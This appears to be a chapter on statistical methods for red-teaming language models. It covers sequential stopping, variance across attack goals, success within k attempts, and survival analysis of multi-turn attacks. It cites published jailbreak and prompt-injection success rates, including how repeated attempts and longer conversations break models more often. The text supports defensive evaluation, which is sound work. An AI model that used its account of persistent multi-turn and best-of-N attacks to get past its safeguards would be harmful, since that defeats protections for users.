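A team can avoid most of these difficulties by deciding in advance which few comparisons will settle the question. *SafeStart* (2026), which tested whether a cost-saving change to some language models makes them less safe, applied Holm's method to a defined set of main comparisons. The researchers chose this set after running the first two models. The paper discloses this and reports which results held up among the five models run afterward, so readers can check findings that had no influence on the choice.

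The retailer could similarly screen its ten prompts in a small experiment and then test only the best one against prompt A in fresh trials. The second experiment needs no correction because it involves only one comparison. The screening trials should stay out of the final analysis, because the winning prompt probably did well partly through luck.

### Stopping when the result looks good

After four rounds, the retailer's p-value is 0.08. If the team runs a fifth round because of this result, but would have stopped at p < 0.05, the 5% threshold no longer limits the risk of a false positive to 5%.

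Even if two prompts are equally good, the observed difference between them drifts up and down as results come in. A test at a planned point gives chance one opportunity to push the difference over the line, and each extra look gives it another. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a paper from medical statistics, gives the overall risk when researchers test at the 5% level each time and stop at the first significant result:

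| Looks at the data | Overall risk of a false positive |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |

With unlimited looks, the risk is 100%. These figures are for normally distributed outcomes, but the pattern is similar for other kinds. A later medical review, *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*, also gives 14% for five looks. *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration*, a guideline for reporting medical trials, gives 19% for five looks, but this matches the figure for ten.

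The retailer has two valid ways to continue. It can treat its forty trials as a pilot and start a new experiment with a size fixed in advance, or it can design the new experiment to allow early stopping.

### Designs that allow early stopping

Group-sequential designs fix the number of looks beforehand and use a stricter threshold at each, so that the overall risk of a false positive stays at 5%. The Pocock design uses the same threshold at every look, about p < 0.016 for five looks. This gives a good chance of stopping early if the difference is large, but the maximum number of trials is about 23% higher than in an experiment with a single look.

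The O'Brien–Fleming version sets a very strict threshold at first and relaxes it later. The kidney-treatment trial in *Comparison of two strategies for initiating renal replacement therapy* planned three analyses, after 90, 180 and 270 deaths, with thresholds of 0.15%, 1.81% and 4.37%. This raised the planned number of patients only from 546 to 560. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) found that four O'Brien–Fleming analyses raised the maximum sample size from 50 subjects to 51.1. It still favored Pocock's method, which did better on the paper's measure of evidence relative to sample size.

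The natural time for the retailer to check its results is at the end of a complete round, because stopping halfway through could leave one prompt with more of the easy goals. Whichever design the retailer uses, stopping early tends to exaggerate the difference, because the experiment ends when the observed gap is unusually large.

Other methods allow a team to check the results after every trial and stop whenever it likes. Many rely on e-values, which work like winnings in a fair bet. Suppose the team pairs trials of prompts A and B on the same goal in the same round, and considers only the pairs in which the attacker broke exactly one prompt. If the prompts are equally strong, the broken one is as likely to be A as B. The team starts with a stake of 1 and multiplies it by 1.6 each time the attacker broke only A and by 0.4 each time the attacker broke only B. The average of 1.6 and 0.4 is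 1, so the team cannot expect to gain if the prompts are equally strong.

The chance that a fair bet of this kind ever multiplies the stake by 20 is at most 1 in 20. The team can therefore stop and declare A weaker as soon as the stake reaches 20 times its starting value, with at most a 5% risk of a false positive. Seven pairs in which the attacker broke only A, and none in which it broke only B, would be enough (1.6⁷ is about 27). If the attacker's true success rates were 45% against A and 15% against B, the team would need about 30 pairs on average, though an unlucky run could take much longer.

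*Bayes, E-values and Testing* (2026) reports a simulation of this type of bet on data with no real effect. The simulation checked the e-value after every observation, up to 500, and stopped if it reached 20. The false positive rate was 4.2%. It was 22.5% in a variant where each bet was chosen using the same data it was betting on, so the team must fix each bet before seeing the result.

*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, notes that always-valid methods have less power than a test at a single planned size. In the example above, an ordinary test planned for a fixed number of pairs would need only six to none, compared with seven to none for the bet. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, propose a way to reduce this loss of power. A team using their method plans an ordinary test with a fixed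 number of trials. After each trial, it calculates the probability that this test will end up significant, assuming that the remaining trials show no real effect. It stops early if the probability crosses a preset threshold. The method works with any fixed-sample test, so the retailer could keep Fisher's test.

### Sequential tests of language models

Researchers have recently begun to use these designs to evaluate AI models. In *Stop Guessing When to Stop Testing*, Arviv, Greenewald and colleagues (2026) applied Pocock's method to existing results from a leaderboard of models that process images and text. They compared 1,000 pairs of models, adding 100 examples at a time and stopping when the difference became significant. When two models differed by more than 2 points, stopping early usually saved at least 60% of the examples. When they differed by less than 1.2 points, the comparison typically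 used the whole dataset without a clear result.

The sequential method separated 76% of the pairs, while a fixed sample of 1,200 examples separated 55%. Most of this advantage probably comes from larger samples, since the sequential method could continue to the full dataset of about 14,400 examples when a pair was close. It is fair to conclude that the method uses more examples where they are needed. Arviv and colleagues did not correct for comparing many pairs, and they point out that some sequential methods assume independent observations. Red-teaming trials that share goals would violate this assumption unless the team allowed for clustering.

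A sequential test can also check one system against a fixed standard. *AgentAssay* (2026), a method for testing whether an update has made an AI agent worse, uses the sequential probability ratio test, which dates from the 1940s. After each trial, the test compares how likely the results so far would be under two possible pass rates, and it stops when the ratio of those likelihoods is large or small enough. In one example, the agent should pass 90% of trials, and the tester wants to detect a fall to 80%. A fixed design needs about 109 trials, while the sequential test needs about 52 on average if the agent still meets the standard. If the agent has fallen to 80%, *AgentAssay* gives an average of 34, but the usual formula gives about 54. With either figure, the sequential test needs on average about half as many trials as the fixed design, or fewer.

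Red teams often choose their next attack based on the last result, and none of the designs so far allows for this. In *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026) developed e-value tests for audits in which the auditor chooses cases and decides when to stop as results come in. Some of their audits reached a conclusion after only 20 observations. The tests check whether the system falls below a set standard on any sizable group of inputs. Zhou and colleagues stress that results from cases chosen this way cannot be used to estimate average performance. The retailer could use such an audit to look for a weakness in prompt B, but not to measure how much B lowers the attack success rate.

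A team may also want to stop once its estimate is precise enough, whichever prompt is ahead. Hsu and Shekhar (2026), in *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models*, explain that an ordinary confidence interval isn't designed for this because its guarantee holds only for a number of observations fixed in advance. They instead use confidence sequences, which are intervals that remain valid whenever the team stops. They also tried prioritizing the most informative questions, but choosing questions uniformly at random sometimes worked better.

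*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) presents optstop, Bayesian software for the UK AI Security Institute. It stops sampling when its interval for a success rate becomes narrow enough or stops shrinking. In nine tests on runs of about 2,000 trials, it would have skipped 57% to 97% of the trials, and the average score changed by only 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. However, optstop targets the width of the interval and doesn't guarantee how often the interval contains the true value. In one simulation, nominal 94% intervals contained it only about 80% of the time.

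This matters most when attacks rarely succeed, since a short run of failures can make the interval look narrow before any success has occurred. When the estimated rate is below 1%, optstop therefore multiplies the interval's width by five before checking whether to stop. Users can adjust that factor, and a red team testing a strong defense has good reason to be cautious, because it could miss the few successes it is looking for if it stops early.

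## Dividing the budget between goals and repeated attempts

The retailer can spend a larger budget on new attack goals or on more trials of the goals it already has. New goals are usually more useful for finding out which prompt has the lower average attack success rate. To measure how often an attacker would succeed within ten attempts, the retailer needs about ten trials on every goal, so it can afford fewer goals.

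### Variation between goals and within them

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) splits the variance of a measured score into two parts. One comes from the choice of questions, which here are attack goals, and the other comes from chance in the model's replies to each goal.

Let x be the attacker's true chance of success on a goal, and Var(x) the variance of that chance across goals. Let σ² be the variance of a single trial on a given goal, averaged over goals. If the team runs K trials on each of n goals (K is the m of the design effect), the variance of the measured success rate is

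[Var(x) + σ²/K] / n.

Adding repeats reduces only the contribution from chance variation (the second term), while adding goals also reduces that from variation between goals (the first term). For a fixed total of n × K trials, the second term is the same however the team divides them between goals and repeats. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) also finds this for AI models used as graders.

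In Miller's example, the chances of success are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so Var(x) is 1/12 and σ² is 1/6. Running two trials per goal instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, running four cuts it in half, and no number of repeats can cut it by more than two thirds. This limit is lower when goals differ more in their chances of success. In the 21 scenarios that Jain and colleagues tested, ρ was about 0.63, so even unlimited repeats would remove only about 37% of the variance.

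### Miller's formula for paired comparisons

For an experiment that tests both prompts on the same goals, Miller gives the number of goals needed:

n = (z for significance + z for power)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ²

- n is the number of independent goals, each tested under both prompts.
- The z values are 1.96 and 0.84, as before, for 5% significance and 80% power.
- δ (delta) is the smallest true difference in average success rate that the team wants to detect.
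- K_A and K_B are the numbers of trials per goal under prompts A and B.
- σ²_A and σ²_B are the average variances of a single trial on a given goal under each prompt.
- ω² (omega squared) is the variance, across goals, of the true difference between the prompts. It equals Var(x_A) + Var(x_B) − 2Cov(x_A, x_B), where the covariance is positive if the goals that are easy under one prompt tend to be easy under the other.

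A team with a fixed number of goals can turn the formula around to find the smallest difference it could detect:

δ = 2.80 × √[(ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / n]

Miller works through a test with 198 questions, σ² = 1/6 for each of two models, and ω² = 1/9. Raising K from 1 to 10 cuts the smallest detectable difference from 13.2 to 7.5 percentage points. (More exact arithmetic gives 13.3 and 7.6. Miller also says that these variances correspond to a correlation of 0.5 between the models' scores, but they correspond to 1/3. With a correlation of 0.5, ω² would be 1/12 and the two differences would be 12.9 and 6.8 points.)

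The same trials would achieve more if the team spread them over new goals:

| Trials per prompt | Smallest detectable difference, repeating 198 goals | Smallest detectable difference, using each goal once |
|---|---|---|
| 198 | 13.3 points | 13.3 points |
| 396 | 10.5 points | 9.4 points |
| 792 | 8.8 points | 6.6 points |
| 1,980 | 7.6 points | 4.2 points |
| 9,900 | 6.8 points | 1.9 points |

With 198 goals, going from 10 to 50 trials per goal adds almost 8,000 trials per prompt but lowers the smallest detectable difference by less than a point. No number of repeats on those goals could get it below 6.6 points, which 792 goals would reach with one trial each.

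The limit comes from ω². If prompt B lowered the attacker's chance of success by the same amount on every goal, ω² would be zero and only the total number of trials would matter. But the effect of real defenses often varies between goals. For example, the extra paragraph that Jain and colleagues added to their targets' prompts stopped every attack in one scenario and none in another.

Breadth also helps in other kinds of testing. On MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) attributes about 80% of the variance in a model's estimated score to differences between questions. Its procedure is therefore to spend the budget on new questions first and try other wordings of the prompt only when the questions run out. *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) cites similar findings from research on search engines,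 where covering more topics can improve a comparison for the same amount of assessment work.

### Why both prompts should face the same goals

If the team tested each prompt on its own set of goals, the covariance term would disappear from the formula, and ω² would rise to Var(x_A) + Var(x_B), or 1/6 in Miller's example. The team would also have to write twice as many goals.

Sharing goals between prompts reduces the number of trials needed, and the reduction grows with the number of repeats. With Miller's variances, it is 11% when K is 1 and 28% when K is 10. Pairing removes variation in goal difficulty, which makes up more of the total once repeats have averaged out some of the chance variation. Miller expects scores to be positively correlated even between unrelated models. Scores for two prompts on the same model will probably be more strongly correlated, so the retailer may need even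 fewer trials than these figures suggest.

### Choosing the number of repeats

Repeats are often cheaper than new goals, because someone has to write each goal and check that it is a real violation. If the team runs K trials per goal under each prompt, the most efficient choice is

K = √[(cost of a new goal / cost of a pair of trials) × (σ²_A + σ²_B) / ω²],

where a pair is one trial under each prompt. Suppose a new goal costs as much as 12 pairs. With Miller's variances, the last fraction is 3, so the best K is √36, or 6. On a budget worth 1,800 pairs, the team could then test 100 goals and detect a difference of about 11 points. With one trial per goal it could detect about 16 points, and with thirty about 15. If new goals cost nothing, one trial per goal would be best.

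The team can estimate both variances from a pilot with at least two trials per goal under each prompt. The variation between trials with the same goal and prompt gives an estimate of σ². To estimate ω², the team measures how much the difference between prompts varies across goals, then subtracts the part expected from chance variation between trials.

If the retailer cares only about its five goals, ω² drops out of the formula, and the team may need some repeats to find out how precise its result is. *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation* (Cheng, Du and colleagues, 2026) considers 880 programming tasks with five planned runs each. If all five runs of every task agree, one run per task gives the exact average, but an evaluator who has only those runs can't tell that it is exact.

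Cheng and colleagues therefore run every task once and a random sample of 220 tasks a second time. If the two runs rarely disagree, the evaluator can justify a narrower confidence interval. In tests on recorded results, for 15 of 16 model configurations, this design gave narrower intervals on average than choosing 1,100 runs at random, with a median reduction of 30.6%. A team that treats its goals as a sample doesn't need repeats for this purpose, because the spread of results across goals already reflects both variation between goals and variation between attempts at the same goal.

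### Repeat counts in published studies

Some recommended repeat counts are meant to identify a model's usual response to each request, rather than to divide a budget between goals and attempts. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) sent 876 harmful requests to four small open models 20 times each, using four temperatures and five random seeds. A judge labeled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single response matched the majority label of all 20 for 92.5% of requests. The majority label of three responses matched it 95.1% of the time, which met Larsen's 95% standard, and the majority label of ten matched it 97.8% of the time.

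These percentages are high partly because 68% of the requests got the same label all 20 times. For the other 32%, a single response gave the wrong label about 23% of the time, and three responses still did so about 15% of the time. Larsen recommends more samples at higher temperatures. At a temperature of 1.0, three responses matched the majority of five for only 94.8% of requests.

The standard also concerns the label for each request, whereas the retailer wants the difference between two averages. One trial per goal estimates an average without bias, even when many of the labels are unreliable. A majority label can also hide a danger. If an attacker succeeds in 6 of 20 trials, the majority label is "safe", but an attacker with a 30% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in ten attempts 97% of the time.

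*Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) reports diminishing returns beyond about 20 to 50 samples per prompt. That may be enough for common failures, but if an attacker has a 1% chance of achieving a goal in each trial, all 50 trials will fail about 60% of the time.

Freenor and colleagues ran each of their 384 attacks 50 times, for 19,200 trials. They chose 384 attacks to get a margin of error of 5 percentage points on a single rate, but detecting a true 5-point difference between two conditions with 80% power would take about 1,570 attacks per condition. Their calculation also assumes the attacks are independent, but one generator produced all 384, and the study relied on finding closely similar attacks among them.

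Freenor and colleagues chose 50 repeats mainly to limit the number of trials, since 384 repeats of each attack would have required 147,456. They report that the estimates for individual attacks had stabilized by 50 repeats, although the estimate for an attack that works half the time still has a margin of error of 14 percentage points. Repeating attacks suited their purpose, which was to find similar attacks with different success rates and use them to improve the generator, but it would be an inefficient way to compare averages. If the attacks varied in difficulty as in Miller's example, running 384 attacks 50 times each would estimate the average to within 2.9 points, while running 19,200 different attacks once each would estimate it to within 0.7.

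### Success within k attempts

How often a persistent attacker succeeds depends on how the success rate varies between goals, as well as on its average. If an attacker has probability p of success on each attempt at a goal, and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. The overall rate of success within k attempts is the average of this quantity over all goals.

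For a given average success rate per attempt, the share of goals achieved within k attempts is highest when all goals are equally hard. Suppose attacks succeed 10% of the time on average under each of two prompts. Under the first, every goal has a 10% chance per attempt, so about 65% of goals are achieved at least once in ten attempts. Under the second, one goal in ten always succeeds and the rest never do, so ten attempts achieve 10% of goals, the same as one attempt.

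The two measures can therefore rank prompts in opposite orders. If 15% of goals always succeeded under the second prompt and the rest never did, it would be worse than the first for a single attempt (15% against 10%) and much better for ten (15% against 65%). The retailer should base k on how many attempts a real attacker could make before someone noticed. An attacker could also put the same effort into fewer, longer conversations.

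If the team runs K trials on a goal and c of them succeed, it can estimate success within k attempts as the share of all possible sets of k trials that include at least one success:

1 − C(K − c, k) / C(K, k)

Here C(K, k) is the number of ways to choose k trials from K. With one success in four trials, three of the six possible pairs include the success, so the estimate for two attempts is 50%. Putting the observed rate of 25% into 1 − (1 − p)² gives 44%. On average, this shortcut underestimates the success rate for two attempts.

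The estimator works only if the number of trials per goal (K) is at least the number of attempts (k), so measuring success within ten attempts takes at least ten trials per goal. A budget of 1,000 trials per prompt then covers at most 100 goals, which the unpaired formula gives as just enough to detect a fall from 65% to 45%.

The team could save trials by moving on to the next goal after the first success, but dividing all successes by all trials can then understate the average success rate per trial. If half the goals always succeed and half never do, stopping work on each goal at the first success or after ten failures gives one success in every 11 trials, or 9%, when the true average is 50%.

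### Comparisons with unequal numbers of attempts

Chouldechova and colleagues criticized one study for comparing the best of 392 responses with a single response. The researchers had collected eight responses to each request under each of 49 settings, and a scoring model picked the most promising of the 392 for the judge. The rival method refined its attack over 500 steps, but the researchers tested only the final version, once. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would count the rival method as successful if any of 392 of those 500 versions succeeded.

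They also show how much repetition alone can achieve. They sent 160 plain requests to a Llama 2 model 50 times each at a high temperature, and 83% of the requests succeeded at least once. Another study, which used the best of about 50 responses, had reported 88% for the strongest of 17 attack methods on the same model and less than 60% for most of the others. The two studies used different judges, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. Still, a study that reports the best of k responses for an attack should also report the best of k for the plain request.

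Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, reversed the ranking of two attack methods by changing how many responses each could use per goal. With one response per goal, DeepInception succeeded on 32% of 50 goals, while a rewriting method with up to 25 succeeded on 64%. When both could use up to five, DeepInception succeeded on 66% and rewriting on 16%.

Chance in the individual trials is unlikely to explain such large gaps. But the number of attempts may not explain the whole reversal, because rewriting also went from five parallel searches to one. Nguyen and colleagues did not repeat the experiment to see how much the results varied between runs.

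The ranking of two methods can change with the number of attempts, even when both get the same number. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that, on one target, the method with the lower success rate on a single attempt had overtaken the other by 15 attempts (*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*).

### Published rates at several attempt counts

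Developers and testing companies now sometimes publish attack success rates after different numbers of attempts, mostly for prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives rates for that model after 1, 10 and 100 attempts. The Space Lab's *Claude Opus 5 Just Crushed AI Prompt Injection Attacks* (2026) repeats published figures for Opus 5 after 1 and 15 attempts. The table compares these and two earlier examples with the rates expected if every goal were equally hard and attempts were independent.

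| Target | One attempt | Several attempts | Expected if all goals were equally hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% within 10 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% within 100 | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, no safeguards | 17.8% | 78.6% within 200 | nearly 100% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% within 15 | 38% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% within 15 | 3% |

The observed rates are all lower than the expected ones, most likely because some goals are much harder than others. The rows for GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 5 come from the same test, but the other rows can't be used to rank the models because their tests and attempt counts differ.

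The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* compares the two models' attack success rates after 15 attempts, giving 5.5% for Opus 4.8 and 2.0% for Opus 5. VentureBeat likewise reports that safeguards lowered the rate of successful attacks on Opus 4.6 within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%.

Readers also need to know what counts as an attempt. In December 2026, the testing company Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI risks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers compromised Gemini 4 Argon 2.3% of the time within 15 attacks, and Nemotron 3.5 Super VL 94.3% of the time. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often*, these were 15 different attacks. Repeating one attack 15 times is a different test, and would probably give a lower rate if the attacks vary in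 strength.

### Predicting success after more attempts

Measuring success within 1,000 attempts directly takes 1,000 trials per goal. Feng and colleagues predict it from fewer by assuming that the success probabilities of different goals follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. They fit its two parameters, α and β, to the number of successes on each goal. Under this assumption, the share of goals that remain unbroken after many attempts follows a power law. If the team has measured success within K attempts, its prediction for a larger number k is

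success within k = 1 − (1 − success within K) × (K/k)^α.

Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore multiplies the unbroken share by the same factor. For Claude Opus 4.5, the unbroken share fell from 66.4% after 10 attempts to 37% after 100, a factor of 0.56. If that factor held for the next tenfold increase, the success rate within 1,000 attempts would be about 79%.

Feng and colleagues tested the method on 159 harmful requests, with 12 combinations of attack method, target and judge. They used 100 attempts per request to predict the success rate within 1,000 attempts, with an average error of 1.66 percentage points and a maximum of about 6. Simply putting each request's observed success rate into 1 − (1 − p)^k gave an average error of 12.04 points. This formula gives a request with no success in 100 attempts a zero chance of ever succeeding, so it underestimates what a persistent attacker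 can do. The number of requests mattered less, and the new method's average error was only 2.9 points with 40 requests.

Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes the power law. In experiments on small open models, with 400 requests and up to 10,000 attempts at each, the exponent rose from about 0.1 at two attempts to more than 2 after several hundred. If the exponent keeps rising, a prediction that holds it fixed will make a model look safer than it is.

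In Biroli's alternative, success probabilities follow a roughly log-normal distribution, with fewer extremely hard goals than a Beta distribution. Using data from the first 100 attempts, it predicted the share of goals still unbroken after more attempts to within a factor of about 1.2 on two models, while the Beta method was off by a factor of 1.7 to 2. Biroli's main judge was unreliable (a human audit found that only 14% of the responses it flagged on one model were harmful), but the alternative also predicted better than the Beta method with stricter judging.

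The dispute sometimes matters little for the success rate itself. On the smaller of the two models, the methods were equally accurate up to about 300 attempts and diverged only once the success rate had passed 99.9%. With a finite list of goals, the end of the curve also depends almost entirely on the single hardest goal, so it is a poor guide to the others.

Feng and colleagues' results support a tenfold extrapolation when the attacks and targets resemble theirs. Comparing two prompts is more demanding because the prediction errors for A and B may not cancel. If the retailer expects attackers to make 20 attempts, running 20 trials per goal under each prompt is safer than predicting the result from four trials.

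## How a three-turn limit changes the comparison

An attacker with more time can start new conversations or continue the ones already open. The retailer's experiment allowed only new conversations, because every trial stopped after three turns. Under prompt A, 11 of the 20 trials reached that limit without a success, and under prompt B, 17 did. The team scored all 28 as failures, but it can't tell from these trials whether the attacker would have succeeded with a fourth turn.

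Statisticians call such a trial censored, because observation stopped before the event of interest occurred. *Survival Analysis Part I* (Clark, Bradburn and colleagues, 2003) lists the usual causes in cancer studies: a patient has not relapsed when the study closes, drops out, or has some other event that makes further follow-up impossible. In each case, the researchers know only that the time to relapse is longer than the time they observed the patient. In red teaming, time is measured in turns, the event is the attacker's first success, and the turn limit ends observation at the same turn for every conversation in which the attacker has not yet succeeded.

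The rates of 45% and 15% are still valid estimates of success within three turns. They probably underestimate success in longer conversations, and the error may be much larger for one prompt than for the other.

### The chance of success at each turn

The hazard at a given turn is the chance that the attacker succeeds at that turn, among conversations that are still unbroken when it begins. If h₁ is the hazard at turn one, h₂ the hazard at turn two, and so on, a conversation survives t turns with probability (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_t). The cumulative success rate is the rest:

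F(t) = 1 − (1 − h₁)(1 − h₂)…(1 − h_t)

Suppose the retailer's logs show when each of the nine successes under prompt A occurred:

| Turn | Conversations still unbroken | Successes | Hazard | Cumulative success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 4 | 20.0% | 20% |
| 2 | 16 | 3 | 18.8% | 35% |
| 3 | 13 | 2 | 15.4% | 45% |

The hazard falls slightly here, which can happen even if the assistant doesn't grow more careful as a conversation goes on. Suppose the attacker has a 40% chance of success at every turn on half the goals and a 2% chance on the other half. The hazard over all goals is 21% at turn one and about 3% at turn eight, although no goal has become harder. By then the attacker has achieved nearly all the easy goals, and most of the remaining conversations are about the hard ones.

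### The Kaplan–Meier estimate

The calculation in the table is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. When every trial runs until it succeeds or reaches the same limit, the result at that limit is the ordinary success rate, here 9 out of 20. The method is useful when some trials stop early for other reasons.

For example, suppose a provider outage cuts off four of the 20 trials after an unsuccessful first turn. The attacker succeeds in 4 of 20 conversations at turn one, 3 of the remaining 12 at turn two, and 2 of the remaining 9 at turn three. The hazards are 20%, 25% and 22%, and F(3) is 53%. Scoring the interrupted trials as failures would give 9 of 20, or 45%, which is too low because the attacker never got a second or third turn in those trials. Leaving them out would give 9 of 16, or 56%, which is too high because it ignores four unsuccessful first turns.

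Clark and colleagues warn that the method is valid only if the interrupted cases had the same prospects as those that continued. Random outages meet this condition. If an attacker abandons hopeless conversations, however, the promising ones remain and the estimate comes out too high. If the assistant itself ends a suspicious conversation, the team should count the trial as unbroken all the way to the limit, because ending the conversation is part of the defense and reduces the attacker's chance in it to zero.

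*Time-to-Inconsistency* (Li, Krishnan and Padman, 2025) applies this kind of analysis to 36,951 conversation turns from nine language models. Each conversation started with a correct answer, which the user then challenged up to eight times. The event was the model's first wrong answer, so the study measures whether models give in to pressure about facts, not whether they comply with harmful requests. In a test set of 140 conversations, 52 were still correct after eight challenges. The other 88 failed at turn 5.7 on average, so more than half of the failures must have come after turn three.

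Hu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *SaFeR-Steer*, applied the Kaplan–Meier formula to conversations in which a user tries to lead a model toward unsafe replies over up to ten turns. At each turn, they divided the number of conversations that failed by the number still at risk. A judge scored replies from −3 to 3, and any score below 2 counted as a failure. This threshold is too strict for measuring attack success, because the scoring guide gives a bare refusal only 0 or 1. With a threshold of zero, which they also tried and which counts only harmful replies as failures, an estimated 9% of conversations had no failure in ten turns before the researchers' safety training, and 80% had none afterward. The original threshold gave 4% and 71%, so the benefit of the training doesn't depend on whether bare refusals count as failures.

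The same study shows how much censoring can matter. For the smaller of two untrained models, 82% of the conversations contained an unsafe reply, but the Kaplan–Meier estimate implies that 94% would have failed by turn eight. The conversations ranged from one to ten turns, so many ended before they could fail. However, 94% may be too high, because a conversation written to last three turns probably reaches its dangerous request by turn three, and extra turns might have added less risk than the later turns of a longer conversation. If the two measures use different thresholds for an unsafe reply, that could also explain part of the gap.

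*Helpful to a Fault* (Talokar, Tarun and colleagues, 2026) counted attack strategies rather than turns in its survival analysis, trying up to ten strategies on each of 176 prompts and allowing up to ten turns for each strategy. Its Kaplan–Meier curves therefore show success by number of strategies tried and don't show which successes a shorter conversation would have missed. The confidence intervals are probably too narrow, because the standard formula treats the 176 prompts as independent when they are four versions each of 44 tasks.

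### A reversal after turn three

In an invented example, an attacker who has not yet succeeded has a 10% chance of success at each turn under prompt A. Under prompt B, the chance is 2% at each of the first three turns and 25% at each turn from the fourth to the eighth. This could happen if B makes the assistant more cautious at first but its instruction has less effect as the conversation gets longer.

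| Turn limit | Success rate under A | Success rate under B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 2% |
| 3 | 27% | 6% |
| 4 | 34% | 29% |
| 5 | 41% | 47% |
| 8 | 57% | 78% |

B looks more than four times as safe as A with a limit of three turns, but it is clearly worse with a limit of eight. By the sample-size formula for independent trials, 45 three-turn trials per prompt would give an experiment 80% power to detect B's advantage, and 77 eight-turn trials per prompt would give the same power to detect its disadvantage. Each experiment's result would be correct for the turn limit it used.

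If B's hazard were the same fraction of A's at every turn, the ranking could not reverse. Statisticians call this assumption proportional hazards, and the widely used Cox model relies on it to summarize a comparison in one number. In the invented example, B's hazard is a fifth of A's for three turns and then two and a half times A's. Li and colleagues tested the assumption on their conversations and found that it failed for abrupt changes between one user message and the next, because the effect of these changes on the hazard varied over the conversation. This is a reason to check the assumption before relying on a single ratio, though it doesn't show that the ranking of two system prompts would reverse.

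Survival curves sometimes cross in medical trials. *Treating non-responders* describes cancer immunotherapy trials in which patients on the new treatment did worse at first and better later. One scenario in *A Comparison of Statistical Methods for Time‐To‐Event Analyses in Randomized Controlled Trials* gives the treatment group three times the control group's hazard for two months and 0.43 times afterward. The survival curves then cross at about nine months, so a six-month trial would favor the control even though the treatment gives better long-term survival. In the simulations of *Cancer patient survival can be parametrized to improve trial precision*, trials with crossing curves were more likely to find a benefit when analyzed late.

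*Who Thinks Best Depends on How Long You Let Them* (2026) found a similar result for AI models, though in reasoning rather than attacks. It compared four models under different output-length limits, and the top-ranked model changed with the limit on all three benchmarks. On one benchmark, a limit of 4,096 tokens (word fragments) cut off 59.7% of one model's answers and 0.5% of another's.

Red-teaming studies show that models differ in when they are most likely to give way during an attack. In *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025), some models gave way within one or two turns and others mostly after ten or more. *Risk-Adjusted Harm Scoring for Automated Red Teaming for LLMs in Financial Services* (2026) found that apparent robustness early in an attack did not always last. These studies compare models, so they don't show how often a three-turn limit would reverse the ranking of two prompts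 on the same model.

The team can't solve the problem by projecting the first three turns forward. Assuming that B's early hazard of 2% continues would predict a success rate of 15% within eight turns, when the true rate is 78%. Projection can also overestimate success. In the earlier example with easy and hard goals, the attacker succeeds 42% of the time within three turns. Assuming a constant hazard would predict 77% within eight turns, but the true rate is 57%.

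Summarizing the whole curve in one number can also hide a reversal. Talokar and colleagues add up the cumulative success rates at every step, which gives early successes more weight. Over the eight turns of the invented example, this sum is 2.87 for A and 2.96 for B. The two prompts look almost equally safe, although one is much safer in short conversations and the other in long ones.

### Many short trials or a few long ones

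Suppose the team can afford 24 turns per prompt. It could run eight trials of three turns or three trials of eight. (Trials that succeed early would leave some of these turns unused.) The chance of seeing at least one success is:

| Design | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Eight trials of three turns | 92% | 38% |
| Three trials of eight turns | 92% | 99% |

The design makes no difference for prompt A, because every turn has the same 10% chance of a break. Short trials of prompt B never reach the turns where the assistant is weak. A team looking for any break would probably miss this weakness with eight short trials and almost certainly find it with three long ones.

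Running more three-turn trials narrows the interval around F(3) but provides no data on turns four to eight. With 100 trials, the margin of error on B's 6% is about 5 percentage points, and with 1,000 it is about 1.5.

Late failures can also differ in kind from early ones. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung (2026), in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, ran 84,540 trials of a game with no attacker, in which a model could take a small reward at any of 20 steps or wait for a larger one. When models gave in during the first six steps, 43% of their stated reasons were about impulse or craving. In the last six steps, 16% were, and models more often mentioned fatigue or weighed costs against benefits. A model's stated reasons may not be its real ones, but the change suggests that collecting more early failures would have been a poor way to study the late ones.

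A team with a small budget can compromise by extending only some of its trials. Suppose it runs 100 trials under prompt B for three turns, which leaves about 94 conversations unbroken, and continues 30 of them to turn eight. With about 90 extra turns, the team can estimate F(8) to within about 14 points, which is enough to show that the rate has risen far above 6%. The team must choose the 30 at random, because picking the most promising conversations would inflate the estimate. The Kaplan–Meier method combines all the data, using the 100 trials to estimate the first three hazards and the 30 extended trials to estimate the rest.

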